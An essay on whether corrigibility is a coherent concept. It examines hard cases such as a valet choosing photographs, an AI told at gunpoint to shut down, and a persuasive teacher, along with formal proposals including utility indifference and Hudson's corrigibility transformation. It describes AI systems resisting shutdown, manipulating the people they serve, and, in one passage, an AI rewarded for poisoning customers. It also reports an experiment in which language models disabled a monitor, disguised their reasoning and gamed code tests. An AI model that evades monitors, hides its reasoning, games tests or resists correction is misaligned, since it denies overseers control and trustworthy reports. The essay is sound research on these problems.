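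On this view, as on Boyd's, a natural concept doesn't need sharp boundaries. *Tree* would be a natural abstraction if knowing that something is a tree tells us a lot about it, even if we can't say whether a large shrub counts as one.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one learner can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. Roughly, the concept must account for everything that separate parts of the world have in common, and a learner must be able to work it out from any one of several parts. For example, a coin's bias explains everything that two long series of tosses have in common, and either series is enough to estimate it. The theorems still hold approximately when a concept meets the conditions only approximately, so they can apply to fuzzy concepts. But the paper acknowledges that although humans and AI systems seem to share many concepts in practice,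 nobody can yet guarantee that they do.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing networks with one another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks become more alike in how they represent the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. One of their measures takes the items nearest to each item in both networks and counts how many are the same:

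$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in networks $X$ and $Y$. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of network size. Many similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded across networks, and used the resulting scores to set a baseline. Most of the convergence in overall structure then disappeared.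 Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

Others dispute how much this correction removes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items in each network into a single tree, using the shortest links possible. After the same correction, the trees of more capable networks still had more links in common, so the similarity extends beyond close neighbours. It was weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting the best score over many layers can hide convergence in overall structure, and so treats whether that structure converges as an open question.

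The hypothesis therefore has fair support as a claim about which things resemble each other, but much less as a claim about the distances between them, and a category's boundary depends on those distances. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese largely agreed about which containers were alike but grouped them differently when naming them. Similarly, a network could match our judgments about which actions resemble manipulation but place the boundary of manipulation elsewhere. Adversarial examples are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a network that classifies an obvious panda as a gibbon differs from us on a case far from any boundary we would draw.

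## What kinds of hard case corrigibility has

A network can be wrong about what counts as manipulation only if there is a correct answer. Alignment researchers have published several cases in which they can't say what a corrigible AI would do, or disagree about it. These cases are hard for different reasons, and some count against the concept much more than others.

### The valet and the photographs

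In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) describes corrigibility as, roughly, being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Armstrong also co-wrote the 2015 paper that defined the term. In his main example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will just by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top.

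That would clearly be manipulation. Armstrong thinks it would be much better to bring a representative selection, and better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to judge by and choose photographs that bear on it. But the valet would still have to decide what counts as representative. Suppose the albums contain 300 photographs of one grandnephew and 30 of another, and the valet brings 22. He could keep the proportions and bring 20 of the first and 2 of the second, or he could bring 11 of each, in which case the second grandnephew may well inherit more. If the billionaire has a preference about this, the case is hard only because the valet doesn't know it, and he can ask.

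In Armstrong's harder version of the case, the billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate. The valet knows that the billionaire also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. The valet can look only for kindness, as the billionaire said, or look for flattery too, as the billionaire would probably say if he were more honest with himself. The valet already knows the relevant facts about his employer, so further investigation wouldn't help. A corrigible assistant should accept his principal's instructions and also help him correct mistakes, and these two requirements conflict here because the mistake is in the instructions.

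The coaxing adds some vagueness of degree. One friendly question seems harmless and a week of leading questions doesn't, but no particular question turns help into pressure. Armstrong also asks what the valet should do if only very manipulative techniques would get the billionaire to admit the truth. That version seems easier than he suggests, because corrigibility rules out manipulation even in a good cause. The valet should choose by kindness and leave the billionaire's self-knowledge alone.

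### Which billionaire the valet serves

Now suppose the billionaire is going senile. He partly knows this, and wants the valet to help him decide as he would have decided in his prime. But he is in denial about how much his mind has declined, and his picture of his younger self is seriously wrong. The valet could try to keep the present man in control, or the man he used to be, or the man he imagines he used to be, and each might favour a different grandnephew.

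Even a complete record of the billionaire's life wouldn't settle this, because it is a case of combination vagueness in the word "principal". We normally expect the person who gives the orders to understand them and to hold the values behind them, so we don't have to say which of these makes him the principal. Once he is senile, they no longer go together. Armstrong points out that severe mood swings raise a similar question even if the man's mind is sound. If he is generous on Monday and vindictive on Tuesday, in each mood he would tear up the will he wrote in the other.

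Lawyers handle a version of this problem with a power of attorney that takes effect when the person who signed it loses the capacity to decide. This lets his earlier self bind his later one. The billionaire could make a similar arrangement with his valet. The valet would then know what to do, but that wouldn't show that being corrigible had meant deferring to the earlier self all along.

Max Harms takes the same difficulty much further. In 2024 he published short stories about Cora, a purely corrigible AI, and her principal, Prince. In one he added later, Cora thinks about what a person is and finds that she no longer has a single concept of Prince. She now distinguishes the pattern that makes him who he is from its present physical form, its continuity over time, his legal identity, and his values and memories, so "what Prince wants" has become ambiguous. She is tempted to adopt whichever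 reading seems most natural to her, but takes her confusion as a sign that she may have a flaw. She tells Prince about it and meanwhile keeps as close as she can to her old concept of him. When he can't follow the philosophy, she offers to write it down and then shut herself off, partly to avoid steering him towards a wrong conclusion.

At present this is only open texture, because in living people these things stay together. If someone made a working copy of Prince's mind, the case would become one of combination vagueness, and no further fact about Prince would settle which of the two Cora should obey. But while there is only one Prince, every reading of "principal" refers to the same man, so Cora can report the problem to him without choosing between them. A question about a concept can therefore be very hard even when it is fairly clear what an AI should do. The valet is worse off, because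 he has to choose which photographs to bring.

A reader of Harms's essays raised the more worrying possibility, borrowed from science fiction, of pictures that warp the preferences of anyone who looks at them. If a principal had seen such a picture, we would want an AI to treat him as damaged, not as someone who had changed his mind. But an AI with the wrong concept of a principal would behave exactly like one with the right concept until it was clever enough to make such pictures, so trainers who looked only at behaviour could not tell the two apart. Harms agreed that manipulation is the hardest part of understanding corrigibility.

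### Teaching and persuading

In Armstrong's most difficult case, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him and then help him choose. The valet could stress low administrative costs or appeal to the billionaire's emotions. He could talk mainly about health, animals, or economic development, and could emphasize or play down the billionaire's ties to his community. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's initial ideas, and each would leave him with different values.

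The valet can't resolve the difficulty by asking for the billionaire's criteria, because those are what the billionaire has asked to learn. Knowing everything about the billionaire's present state of mind wouldn't help either if he hasn't yet settled on any. The manager's briefing is hard for the same reason.

Most of the difficulty here is combination vagueness in the word "manipulate". Typical manipulation involves false or slanted information, a hidden purpose, some means of bypassing the victim's judgment, and a result he would have rejected. The charity lesson could lack all of these. The only feature left would be that the valet can foresee where each lesson will lead, and so in effect chooses the result. People disagree about whether that is enough to count as manipulation. The case also involves a conflict, because the valet should help the billionaire decide but also leave the decision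 to him, and any useful help goes some way towards making the decision.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to the post that nearly any of these lessons would be corrigible if the teacher had no ulterior motive. If an AI talks about administrative costs because they make charities easier for it to evaluate, it is incorrigible. If it talks about them because it has noticed the billionaire is frugal, it is corrigible. Ideally, it would describe the different arguments that might convince him and ask which he would endorse being convinced by. That is sensible advice, although the way an AI describes the arguments can also favour one of them.

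Armstrong doubts that we can judge such cases without looking at what the person ends up believing and valuing. He thinks an AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid threats, tricks and slanted information. But avoiding them would be pointless if the AI could still convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation. We would have to compare the person's resulting beliefs and values with some ideal version of them. An AI that could make that comparison would already know most of what people truly value, so it might as well act on those values directly, and corrigibility would add little. Armstrong allows that a range of acceptable outcomes might do instead of a single correct one.

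His argument works against a definition that just lists forbidden techniques. It doesn't work as well against Shah, whose verdict depends on why the AI chose a lesson. But a good motive often doesn't determine which lesson to choose. A valet who wants only to teach still has to decide whether to begin with malaria or with farm animals.

Wei Dai, whose earlier comments had prompted Armstrong to write about corrigibility, offered a case in which the AI has no bad motives. It tells its user that he should probably value something he doesn't value yet, and offers to go through the most important arguments for and against. The AI is sincere, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased because it gives some kinds of argument too much weight and others too little. It also works hard to make the arguments easy to follow, which unintentionally makes them very convincing. The user asks plenty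 of questions, gets honest answers, notices nothing wrong, and ends up convinced of something false.

This AI is corrigible by Shah's standard but apparently not by Armstrong's. We know all the relevant facts of the story, so our disagreement doesn't come from ignorance. This is another case of combination vagueness, because the AI produces the bad result of manipulation without the intent. Christiano, whose account of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, treated the outcome as an ordinary moral error of the sort people also make when they deliberate alone. Wei Dai answered that he wanted an AI at least as competent in philosophy as in science or persuasion, not one that never made moral errors.

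If the user in this story learned about the AI's bias, he would tell the AI, and it would change. That seems a good reason to call the AI corrigible and to conclude that corrigibility doesn't protect people from everything. But he may never learn about the bias, because the AI has persuaded him that its way of weighing arguments is right.

### Orders that conflict

Harms gives an edge case of his own. Prince, held at gunpoint by an intruder, tells Cora to shut down immediately and without protest. The intruder intends to alter her so that she serves him instead. If she obeys, the intruder will very likely take over Prince's control of her. If she doesn't, she disobeys a direct order, and the intruder may shoot Prince. She could also pretend to shut down and wait for a chance to get the upper hand. Harms isn't sure which of these is corrigible and doesn't expect everyone to agree.

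More facts would settle some versions of this case. If Prince and Cora had agreed on a code word for orders given under threat, she would know whether he meant this one. Without such facts, two parts of corrigibility conflict, because Cora should both accept shutdown and preserve her principal's ability to correct her.

As with the translator's pun, a short ruling could settle the conflict, but people might choose opposite rulings. One reader suggested that Cora could commit in advance to staying on in such situations and let potential intruders know, which would remove their reason to threaten Prince. The opposite ruling is that she always shuts down when a principal tells her to. This is also reasonable, because an AI allowed to decide for itself whether a shutdown order is genuine could find grounds for doubting almost any order.

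Harms leans towards shutdown in a related story. Prince has told Cora to treat his friend Harry as a principal too. While Prince is asleep, Harry orders her to shut down so that he can alter her mind himself. She shouts to wake Prince, asks Harry whether he is sure, and then obeys, even though Prince will probably lose control of her. If she should obey Harry, it is hard to see why she should disobey Prince when he is held at gunpoint.

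In another story, Harry wants Cora to mass-produce a new drug and Prince forbids it. She checks that they really disagree, then refuses, because setting up a factory would have larger and less predictable effects than doing nothing. Harms thinks she was free to do either. No further fact would show which man to obey, so this is also a conflict of demands, but the demands come from two people rather than from two parts of the concept. A soldier whose two commanding officers give opposite orders has the same problem, and nobody concludes that "obedient" is a muddled word. An organisation can solve it by deciding who outranks whom. Harms accepts that corrigibility is not a general solution to disputes among principals, and it seems unfair to expect it to be one.

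### Christiano's test by questioning

In his reply to Armstrong, Christiano agreed that nobody had precisely defined corrigibility. But he thought that questioning an AI about its aims might give the concept a clear boundary. Suppose an AI has a pleasant conversation with him to make him value something without his realising it. If he asks what it is trying to achieve and it tells him, he can explain that he doesn't want it to influence him in this way, and it will adjust. If it lies or ignores him, that is a much more brazen failure than the original conversation.

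He can then ask related questions. A false answer will probably contradict something else the AI has told him, unless the AI invents more lies to cover it. He argued that after enough questions, we should be able to tell whether the AI is behaving corrigibly or working hard to undermine our understanding of the situation. He saw "no blurry ground" between the two. The distinction could therefore serve as a definition even if nobody ran the test in most cases.

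The proposal is clever because it follows the doubtful conversation with others in which a bad AI would have to do something plainly wrong, instead of trying to classify the doubtful conversation itself.

Armstrong thought this was better than the other versions of corrigibility he had seen, but he raised two objections. It is easy to mislead people with true answers. If the billionaire asks a scheming valet what he is trying to achieve, the valet can reply, perhaps truthfully, that he wants to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Christiano did mean to count "unrepresentative" answers as failures, but the valet's original problem was to decide which photographs were representative, so the test needs the same sort of judgment it was meant to replace. Follow-up questions might still expose the scheme, and Armstrong was fairly hopeful that training or formal methods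 could make an AI's answers informative.

His other objection was that the test doesn't help when the AI has to work out what someone's preferences are. A valet who is trying to teach the billionaire about charities can truthfully say so. He can even list the lessons he decided against, and we still wouldn't know whether he chose the right ones.

Wei Dai's honest persuader would also pass. He also asked whose answers should count, the user's before the conversation or the user's now. Christiano hopes that a nearly corrigible AI will accept corrections and become more corrigible, as a ball in a basin rolls to the bottom. If the AI answers to the earlier user, nothing corrects it once it has changed his mind, because the earlier user is no longer there to complain. If it answers to the present user, it may already have changed the person who is correcting it. Christiano chose the present user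 and said that the AI should influence that user's values only in the way he wants. Wei Dai replied that people may have very little idea how they want their values to change, so that the AI's own tendencies would largely decide, and that small errors could compound.

Christiano's distinction between an honest AI and a systematic deceiver is useful, and probably much sharper than the distinction between informing and influencing. But it is sharper because it counts the charity lesson and the honest persuader as corrigible, which Christiano seems willing to accept. He and Wei Dai agreed to list drifting values and poor moral reasoning as separate problems that corrigibility alone doesn't solve, though they disagreed about how serious those problems are.

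### Whether the cases count against unity

Harms compares his edge cases to those of chairs, lakes and molecules, which don't make the core of those concepts complex or controversial. Edge cases of lakes are mostly matters of degree, because the usual doubt is whether a body of water is large enough. Among the published edge cases of corrigibility, only the coaxing case is clearly a matter of degree. In most of the others, things that usually occur together occur separately, as happened when ventilators kept hearts beating after the brain had stopped working.

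We could define "manipulation" by technique, by motive or by result. An AI that hides a copying job from the engineer so that the work will get finished manipulates her on all three definitions, but the definitions differ on the charity lesson. A definition by technique allows any honest lesson, and a definition by motive allows any lesson without an ulterior purpose. A definition by result allows only lessons that bring the billionaire close enough to what he ideally ought to value. These definitions give an AI very different amounts of freedom to shape its principal's values, so the choice between them matters more than a choice between two formulas for orbits that select the same eight planets.

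The share of cases that are hard is also a problem for corrigibility. Few AIs will ever have to deal with an intruder's gun, but assistants routinely select material for busy people and explain subjects to beginners. Harms's unresolved example alone might suggest that hard cases lie at the far edge of the concept, but Armstrong's can arise with something as ordinary as a photo album. Nobody has measured how often informed people would disagree about such tasks, and many of them, such as summarising a train timetable, have a negligible effect on the reader's values. Even so, an AI that gives advice can't avoid hard cases as easily as a zoologist studying horse hearts can avoid mules.

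The share could also rise. A human valet who brings an honest selection of photographs can rarely predict how it will affect the will. This is partly why telling someone the truth usually leaves the decision to him. An adviser who could predict the effect of every honest selection would much more often tell him the truth without leaving the decision to him.

A defender of corrigibility can reply that the concept is narrower than Armstrong makes it and concerns only the power to correct the AI. A billionaire who has learned to care about farm animals can still dismiss his valet, so on this reading the charity lesson isn't a hard case of corrigibility, whether or not it is good teaching. The manager's briefing is still a hard case, because he is deciding whether to replace the AI that writes it. The narrower concept would remove many of the everyday cases, but not all of them, because what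 people value affects what they later want to correct. It also fits poorly with Potham and Harms's broader target of empowering designated human principals to guide and control an AI as well as correct it.

Another possible answer is to treat each request as permitting some influence. In a comment on such a proposal, Harms found it promising that an instruction like "teach me about philosophy" might come with a certain amount of approved influence. But he worried that an AI could use this allowance to make a deal with a propagandist who rewards AIs for brainwashing their principals, so the allowance would have to cover only the kind of influence that teaching normally involves. An allowance would turn part of the charity case into degree vagueness, which is easier to handle. But it would limit only how much the valet may influence the billionaire, not in which direction, and two lessons with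 equal influence could leave the billionaire devoted to different causes.

The clear cases remain clear despite these difficulties. Everyone in the discussion agrees that the valet mustn't stack the albums, and Armstrong thinks incorrigible behaviour is much easier to define than corrigible behaviour. He was working on techniques for weaker forms of corrigibility, such as making an AI indifferent to some of its effects on people. At best, he thinks, these techniques could turn the AI's influence into a random walk instead of a process with a goal. If 100 conversations each shift someone's views by one unit, the total shift is 100 units when the shifts are all in the same direction, but typically about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ when the directions are random. He wouldn't trust such an AI with powerful, long-term decisions, but he would use it as an adviser while people worked out what a more powerful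 one should value.

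## Whether one simple idea generates the clear cases of corrigibility

Almost everyone in these discussions agrees that a corrigible AI stops when told to, reports a broken shutdown button and doesn't deceive its principal. They could agree on this even if corrigibility were only a list of behaviors, just as people agree on the clear cases of jade although the word covers two minerals. If corrigibility is simple, someone who had never seen the list should be able to derive most of it from a shorter idea, just as Suits's definition of a game explains why a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole.

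### A core that aliens might share

Yudkowsky called the search for such an idea the hard problem of corrigibility. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article usually credited to him, describes the problem as building an AI that thinks about itself as its programmers think about it. They believe that it is unfinished, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything drastic without asking. The AI should believe the same things and welcome their attempts to correct it.

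Making an AI uncertain about its goal is not enough to make it corrigible. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 70% chance that its programmers want a bridge and a 30% chance that they want a ferry. By default, it builds whatever comes out best on average, without asking. If its goal depends on what is in the programmers' heads, a sufficiently advanced AI might take them apart to find out, then act on the answer without consulting them again. The AI must also allow that its rule for working out what the programmers want may be wrong, so they must still be able to watch and correct it after it has finished the calculation.

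The solution might be short because it need not mention specifically human values. Aliens who feared they had made mistakes in building an AI would want it to accept repairs, whatever they planned to use it for, and an AI building another AI would want the same. Arbital suggests that an AI could work out how to behave by imagining that it is building a second AI and is prone to errors. It would presumably want the second AI to stop when told, hide nothing and point out broken safety equipment, which covers most of the 2015 definition.

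That is a good reason to look for a core, but it doesn't establish that there is one. Under Arbital's candidate principle, the AI would reason as the "internal conjugate" of an outside force that is building it, a phrase with no standard meaning. Harms objects that an AI could form its own idea of a design error, decide that the programmers were about to make one, and stop them for the sake of the shared project. The principle therefore has to specify whose idea of an error counts, which makes it longer.

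Arbital also warns against relying on a trained-in core that nobody can check formally. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then apply the same principle in unforeseen ways once it is more capable. The article therefore recommends separate safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button, with the core as a backup.

### Deriving obedience and shutdown

In Harms's version of the idea, a corrigible agent cautiously thinks of itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal to fix its flaws and mistakes. He compares this description to a checksum, a short number that a computer can use to check that it copied a file correctly, but not to rebuild the file. People who already understand corrigibility can recognise it in the description, but others may easily misread it.

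He adds that short definitions of "chair" and "lake" mislead people too. A lake is a large inland body of standing water, but many lakes have rivers flowing through them, so a newcomer could badly misunderstand "standing". This is a fair defence of short definitions. But we can clear up the misunderstanding by showing the newcomer a few lakes, while nobody can yet point to an AI that is corrigible in Harms's sense.

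His stories about Cora and her principal, Prince, derive the parts of corrigibility from this idea. Obedience is one of the less obvious ones. Suppose Prince tells Cora to draw pictures of cats:

1. Cora wants Prince to be able to fix her mistakes, including mistakes in what she is doing.
2. By telling her to draw cats, Prince tells her that not drawing cats is a mistake.
3. The pictures themselves don't make him any more able to correct her.
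4. But if she ignored the order, he would lose his easiest way of changing what she does.
5. So she draws the cats.

The second step is the weakest. We wouldn't normally say that someone who asks for a coffee is correcting an error. Harms needs "mistake" to cover anything the principal would like the AI to do differently, and a critic could say that this builds obedience into the definition instead of deriving it.

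The definition gives the right answer on shutdown, even though Cora can't help Prince correct her once she is off. She thinks of herself as a flawed tool, and staying on would give any flaw time to do harm. The same flaw may be what makes staying on seem like a good idea, and she can't settle this by thinking harder, since she would be thinking with the same mind. Prince can repair her more safely while she is off, so she shuts down without arguing. If she is painting his car at the time, she may ask whether to put the paint away first, because spilled paint is hard to undo.

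The first derivation depends mainly on empowering Prince, and the second on Cora's distrust of herself. We could count these as two ideas, but they are closely connected. Prince needs the power to correct Cora because she may be wrong.

Other parts of corrigibility follow more quickly from the same idea. Cora keeps a journal of her thoughts because Prince needs to see them to correct them. When she finds a candle burning in an empty room, she blows it out and tells him, because he can relight the candle but can't recover the burned wax.

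The idea also predicts behavior that a list of attractive properties would leave out. Cora discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers and doesn't mention it, because it wouldn't help Prince correct her and would take up his attention. When he orders her to kill a burglar, she warns him that he won't be able to undo it and suggests disabling the man instead, but she obeys when he insists. These cases, which Harms doesn't present as good outcomes, are evidence that he has a definite idea in mind and isn't just collecting virtues.

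However, Harms already knew which properties he wanted when he wrote the stories. A better test would be to give people the definition and ask them about cases they hadn't seen. Harms did this once, on a very small scale, in a discussion with a reader. In the case they discussed, Alice, who often eats ice cream to cheer herself up, is sad and sends her AI to buy groceries. Ice cream isn't on the list, but a sale leaves some money over, and the AI thinks she would want it to buy some. The reader guessed that an AI trained to do what Alice wants would buy the ice cream but a corrigible AI wouldn't, and Harms agreed.

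### Whether the parts belong together

Another reader of the Cora stories could see why each property was useful, but not why they all belonged to one concept. This reader would start with an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, then add requirements to fill any gaps. Harms compares that to making an animal by building each organ separately. If every half-finished animal is dead, he argues, we learn nothing about whether a whole one would live.

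The comparison assumes that the parts of corrigibility depend on one another as organs do, which is what the reader doubted. The derivations give some support for this. If an AI shows Prince a flaw but ignores his order to fix it, he is hardly better off than if it had hidden the flaw. An obedient AI that hides its flaws is not much use to him either, because he won't know what to order. So the parts have a reason to go together, which jadeite and nephrite lack, but an AI with one part won't necessarily develop the others.

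The same reader found it more natural to think of corrigibility as something added to another goal. On this view, a corrigible AI with a goal of making paperclips and one with a goal of making diamonds would both accept shutdown but otherwise act differently. Harms replied that a fully corrigible AI could always use its spare time to look for its own flaws, so the two would behave identically. The reader preferred to call both AIs corrigible and treat useful self-criticism as a separate property.

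This dispute is partly about how to use the word "corrigible", and Harms restated his claim to avoid that question. He thinks that acceptance of correction, obedience and similar properties follow from a fairly simple goal, and that this goal is safer to train than the alternatives. That could be true even if the reader is right about the word.

*Simplifying Corrigibility* argues for a much narrower concept. Besides their four-part definition, Soares and colleagues gave five minimum requirements for solving the shutdown problem: the AI should (1) shut down when properly asked, (2) not try to prevent shutdown, (3) not try to cause it, (4) not create incorrigible agents, and (5) otherwise pursue some goal. The post keeps only the second, which it takes to also cover changes to the AI's goals. The first follows from the second once there is a working way to shut the AI down, and the third and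 fifth are meant to make the AI useful.

Leaving out the fourth is more surprising, because an AI that accepts shutdown is no safer if it has already built another that won't. *Simplifying Corrigibility* answers that steering a huge asteroid into the Earth would be just as disastrous, and that avoiding both falls under safe exploration, which means avoiding drastic or irreversible actions in general. Researchers could then work on corrigibility and safe exploration separately.

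The narrow concept is easier to state but misses some of the clear cases. An AI that notices a broken shutdown button and says nothing isn't resisting anything, so the narrow concept doesn't rule it out. When a commenter asked about manipulation, the post's author counted it as a failure of safe exploration because its effects would be drastic and permanent. That explanation covers an AI that takes control of its programmers' minds but not Armstrong's valet, because the valet's employer could discover the stacked photo albums and change his will back the following week.

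### Whether obedience brings in everything people want

Including obedience in corrigibility might make it as complicated as human preferences, as one of Harms's readers feared. An AI can't do what people ask unless it understands what they mean, and their meaning can depend on almost anything they care about.

Harms replied that obedience follows from the core and isn't part of its definition. He also pointed out that a goal can refer to something complicated without spelling it out. "Open the safe with the number in my diary" is a short instruction however long the number is. Similarly, "help your principal get what they want" is much shorter than a full account of what anyone wants, and a capable AI can work out the details later.

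This is a good answer to the worry about length, but it helps rival goals just as much. Harms wasn't sure whether corrigibility was simpler than "help your principal get what they want". He rejects the rival as dangerous because an AI could achieve it by making its principal easy to satisfy. We could forbid manipulation and require caution in case the training had gone wrong, but Harms thinks that continuing to add such conditions would lead to either corrigibility or something more complicated.

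Much of the content of corrigibility therefore lies in the ban on manipulation, which is also where many of its hard cases are. The definition can stay short if, as Harms hopes, we can derive what manipulation is from the core. Otherwise, we have to add a separate explanation of manipulation, which Armstrong's charity lesson suggests could be long.

### What MIRI means by "anti-natural"

Researchers at MIRI often call corrigibility *anti-natural*. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the word for its other objection, that corrigibility conflicts with being good at solving problems, and not to deny that corrigibility is a natural concept. Capable AIs learn to get around obstacles, and a programmer who tries to stop an AI is an obstacle to it.

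A goal can be easy to state even if it goes against what capable agents tend to do. One of Harms's examples is Sleepy-Bot, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to switch itself off on the computer where it is running. Most goals give an agent a reason to stay on, so this one is anti-natural in MIRI's sense, but it takes only a line to describe. Similarly, an instruction not to blink when something flies at your eye is simple, but almost nobody can follow it without practice.

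A goal can also be complex without being anti-natural. Suppose an AI wanted to collect the forty pears whose numbers the stallholder drew from a hat. Its goal would need a long description, but it wouldn't be anti-natural, because staying switched on would help the AI achieve it.

Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than all of human value, but that this core would be very hard to find or to reproduce by training on human labels. His reason is that almost any effective way of thinking leads away from deference. So his pessimism isn't evidence that the concept is complicated. But if he is right, a short description will help an AI learn corrigibility less than Harms hopes, because other things the AI learns will push it away from corrigibility.

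*Simplifying Corrigibility* uses a more technical sense of "anti-natural", which covers any property that a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly capture. Suppose two possible histories leave every atom in the same place a century from now, but the AI resisted shutdown in only one of them. A goal that depends only on the final arrangement must score them equally. If the goal can also depend on history, we can just say "never resist shutdown". So a property can be awkward to express in one language and easy in another, as with grue and green.

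### What failed formulas tell us

Researchers have also tried to turn the idea into mathematics. In their 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues examined a method called *utility indifference*, which compensates an AI for being shut down:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$U_N$ measures success at the AI's normal task and $U_S$ measures how well it shuts down. If the AI expects to score 10 without a button press and 2 after one, setting $\theta$ to 8 makes the two equal, so it has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If repairing a broken button would lower its expected score at all, it will leave the button broken, which violates the third part of the paper's definition.

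Harms tried to measure what he thinks a corrigible AI should increase, the principal's power. In a simplified form, his measure is

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}_{v,v' \sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\,\big]$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn at random from $Q$, a fixed range of values that people might have. The term $f(x, y)$ is the outcome the AI brings about when a person's real values are $x$ and their actions express $y$. The formula compares how good the outcome is, judged by $v$, when the person acts on $v$ and when they act on $v'$. If the first outcome is much better, the person's actions make a big difference, which seems a reasonable description of power.

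In 2025, Harms reported that the formula rewards an AI for ruining the world. For example, an AI might serve drinks in a café where half the customers prefer tea and half prefer coffee. A customer's preferred drink is worth 1 to her, the other drink 0, and poison −10. If the AI always serves what she orders, the expression in brackets is $1 - 1 = 0$ when $v$ and $v'$ are the same and $1 - 0 = 1$ when they differ, so the AI scores 0.5 on average.

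Now suppose the AI serves what the customer orders only if she really wants the other drink, and otherwise serves poison. When $v$ and $v'$ are the same, the expression is $-10 - (-10) = 0$. When they differ, it is $1 - (-10) = 11$. The average is 5.5, so the formula prefers this AI. Since real customers nearly always order what they want, the AI would poison nearly all of them.

Removing the subtracted term would remove the reason to serve poison. But an AI given an unclear order might then act on whatever most people tend to want, which could include gathering power. Harms advised discarding the measure except as a cautionary tale. He also gave up his comparison of corrigibility to a basin that draws in nearly corrigible AIs, though he still thinks corrigibility is much simpler than human values.

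These failures are stronger evidence against a short formula than against a shared concept. Everyone who hears about the café can see that the AI isn't empowering its customers, so people must understand something that is missing from the formula. But "empower" seems simple in English partly because we rule out such readings without noticing, and a learner that didn't rule them out would need a longer description.

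There have also been few failed attempts to find a short formula. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one exists, and that each serious attempt has a 10% chance of finding it if it does. After five failures, the probability that it exists is still about 37%. In one discussion of Yudkowsky's view, researchers mentioned only a few unpublished attempts and several hours of meetings, and one of them didn't think this was much evidence of difficulty.

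### A formula for a narrower property

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, has had more success with a narrower definition. It concerns only whether an AI has a reason to avoid changes to its goal that people send through designated channels. A goal is corrigible in this sense if the AI's best actions would be the same even if such changes never took effect. Shutdown counts as one of these changes.

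The method lets the AI refuse any update at no cost, then gives it a new goal that rewards it as if it had refused, with a small bonus for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,[i = 1]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and the subscript $i$ is 0 if the AI refuses updates and 1 if it accepts them. $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is how well the original goal is expected to be met if the AI takes action $a$, refuses any update and keeps pursuing that goal. The bonus $\delta$ applies only when the AI accepts updates. The AI cares only about the reward for its present choice, so it has no reason to keep the same goal later.

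One of Hudson's examples has an AI crossing a grid to reach a target. On the way it must pass a tile that may send a shutdown request, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. With invented numbers and a bonus of 0.1, its choices might look like this:

| Choice | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
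| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The AI goes straight to the target under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original goal and accepts shutdown if asked under the new one. Under the new goal, it doesn't press the button because the detour loses more than it gains, and it doesn't try to provoke a shutdown request because the bonus is for being willing to accept one.

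Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't place value on which goal the AI has. The AI also lets people interrupt it partway through an action. If the results of its actions don't depend on which goal it has, the AI performs as well as before until someone requests an update. An extension makes the AI avoid creating incorrigible agents, but it assumes we already know which actions would create them.

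This is an advance on the shutdown problem, and the formula is short once we can calculate $Q_G$. But the guarantee doesn't cover everything people usually expect of a corrigible AI. The AI might disable a channel if doing so had no downside for it, so Hudson says people must make disruption at least slightly disadvantageous. It might also do serious damage before anyone asked it to stop, or block a shutdown request by accident. The formula doesn't make the AI look for its own flaws or tell people about them, unless the original goal already required that.

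### What researchers have measured in AI models

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by exploiting the tests. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw that they intended to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal and knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time and tried to disguise their reasoning 17.3% of the time. With the new goal, these figures fell to 1.0% and 0.1%.

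Yet with the new goal the models still cheated on 92.2% of the tasks. Hudson intended this, because the new goal keeps the original aim of passing the tests. The models had stopped trying to avoid shutdown but were no more likely to write the code a programmer would want. So an AI can accept correction without having the rest of what Harms means by corrigibility. This doesn't refute Harms, who claims only that acceptance of shutdown follows from the core.

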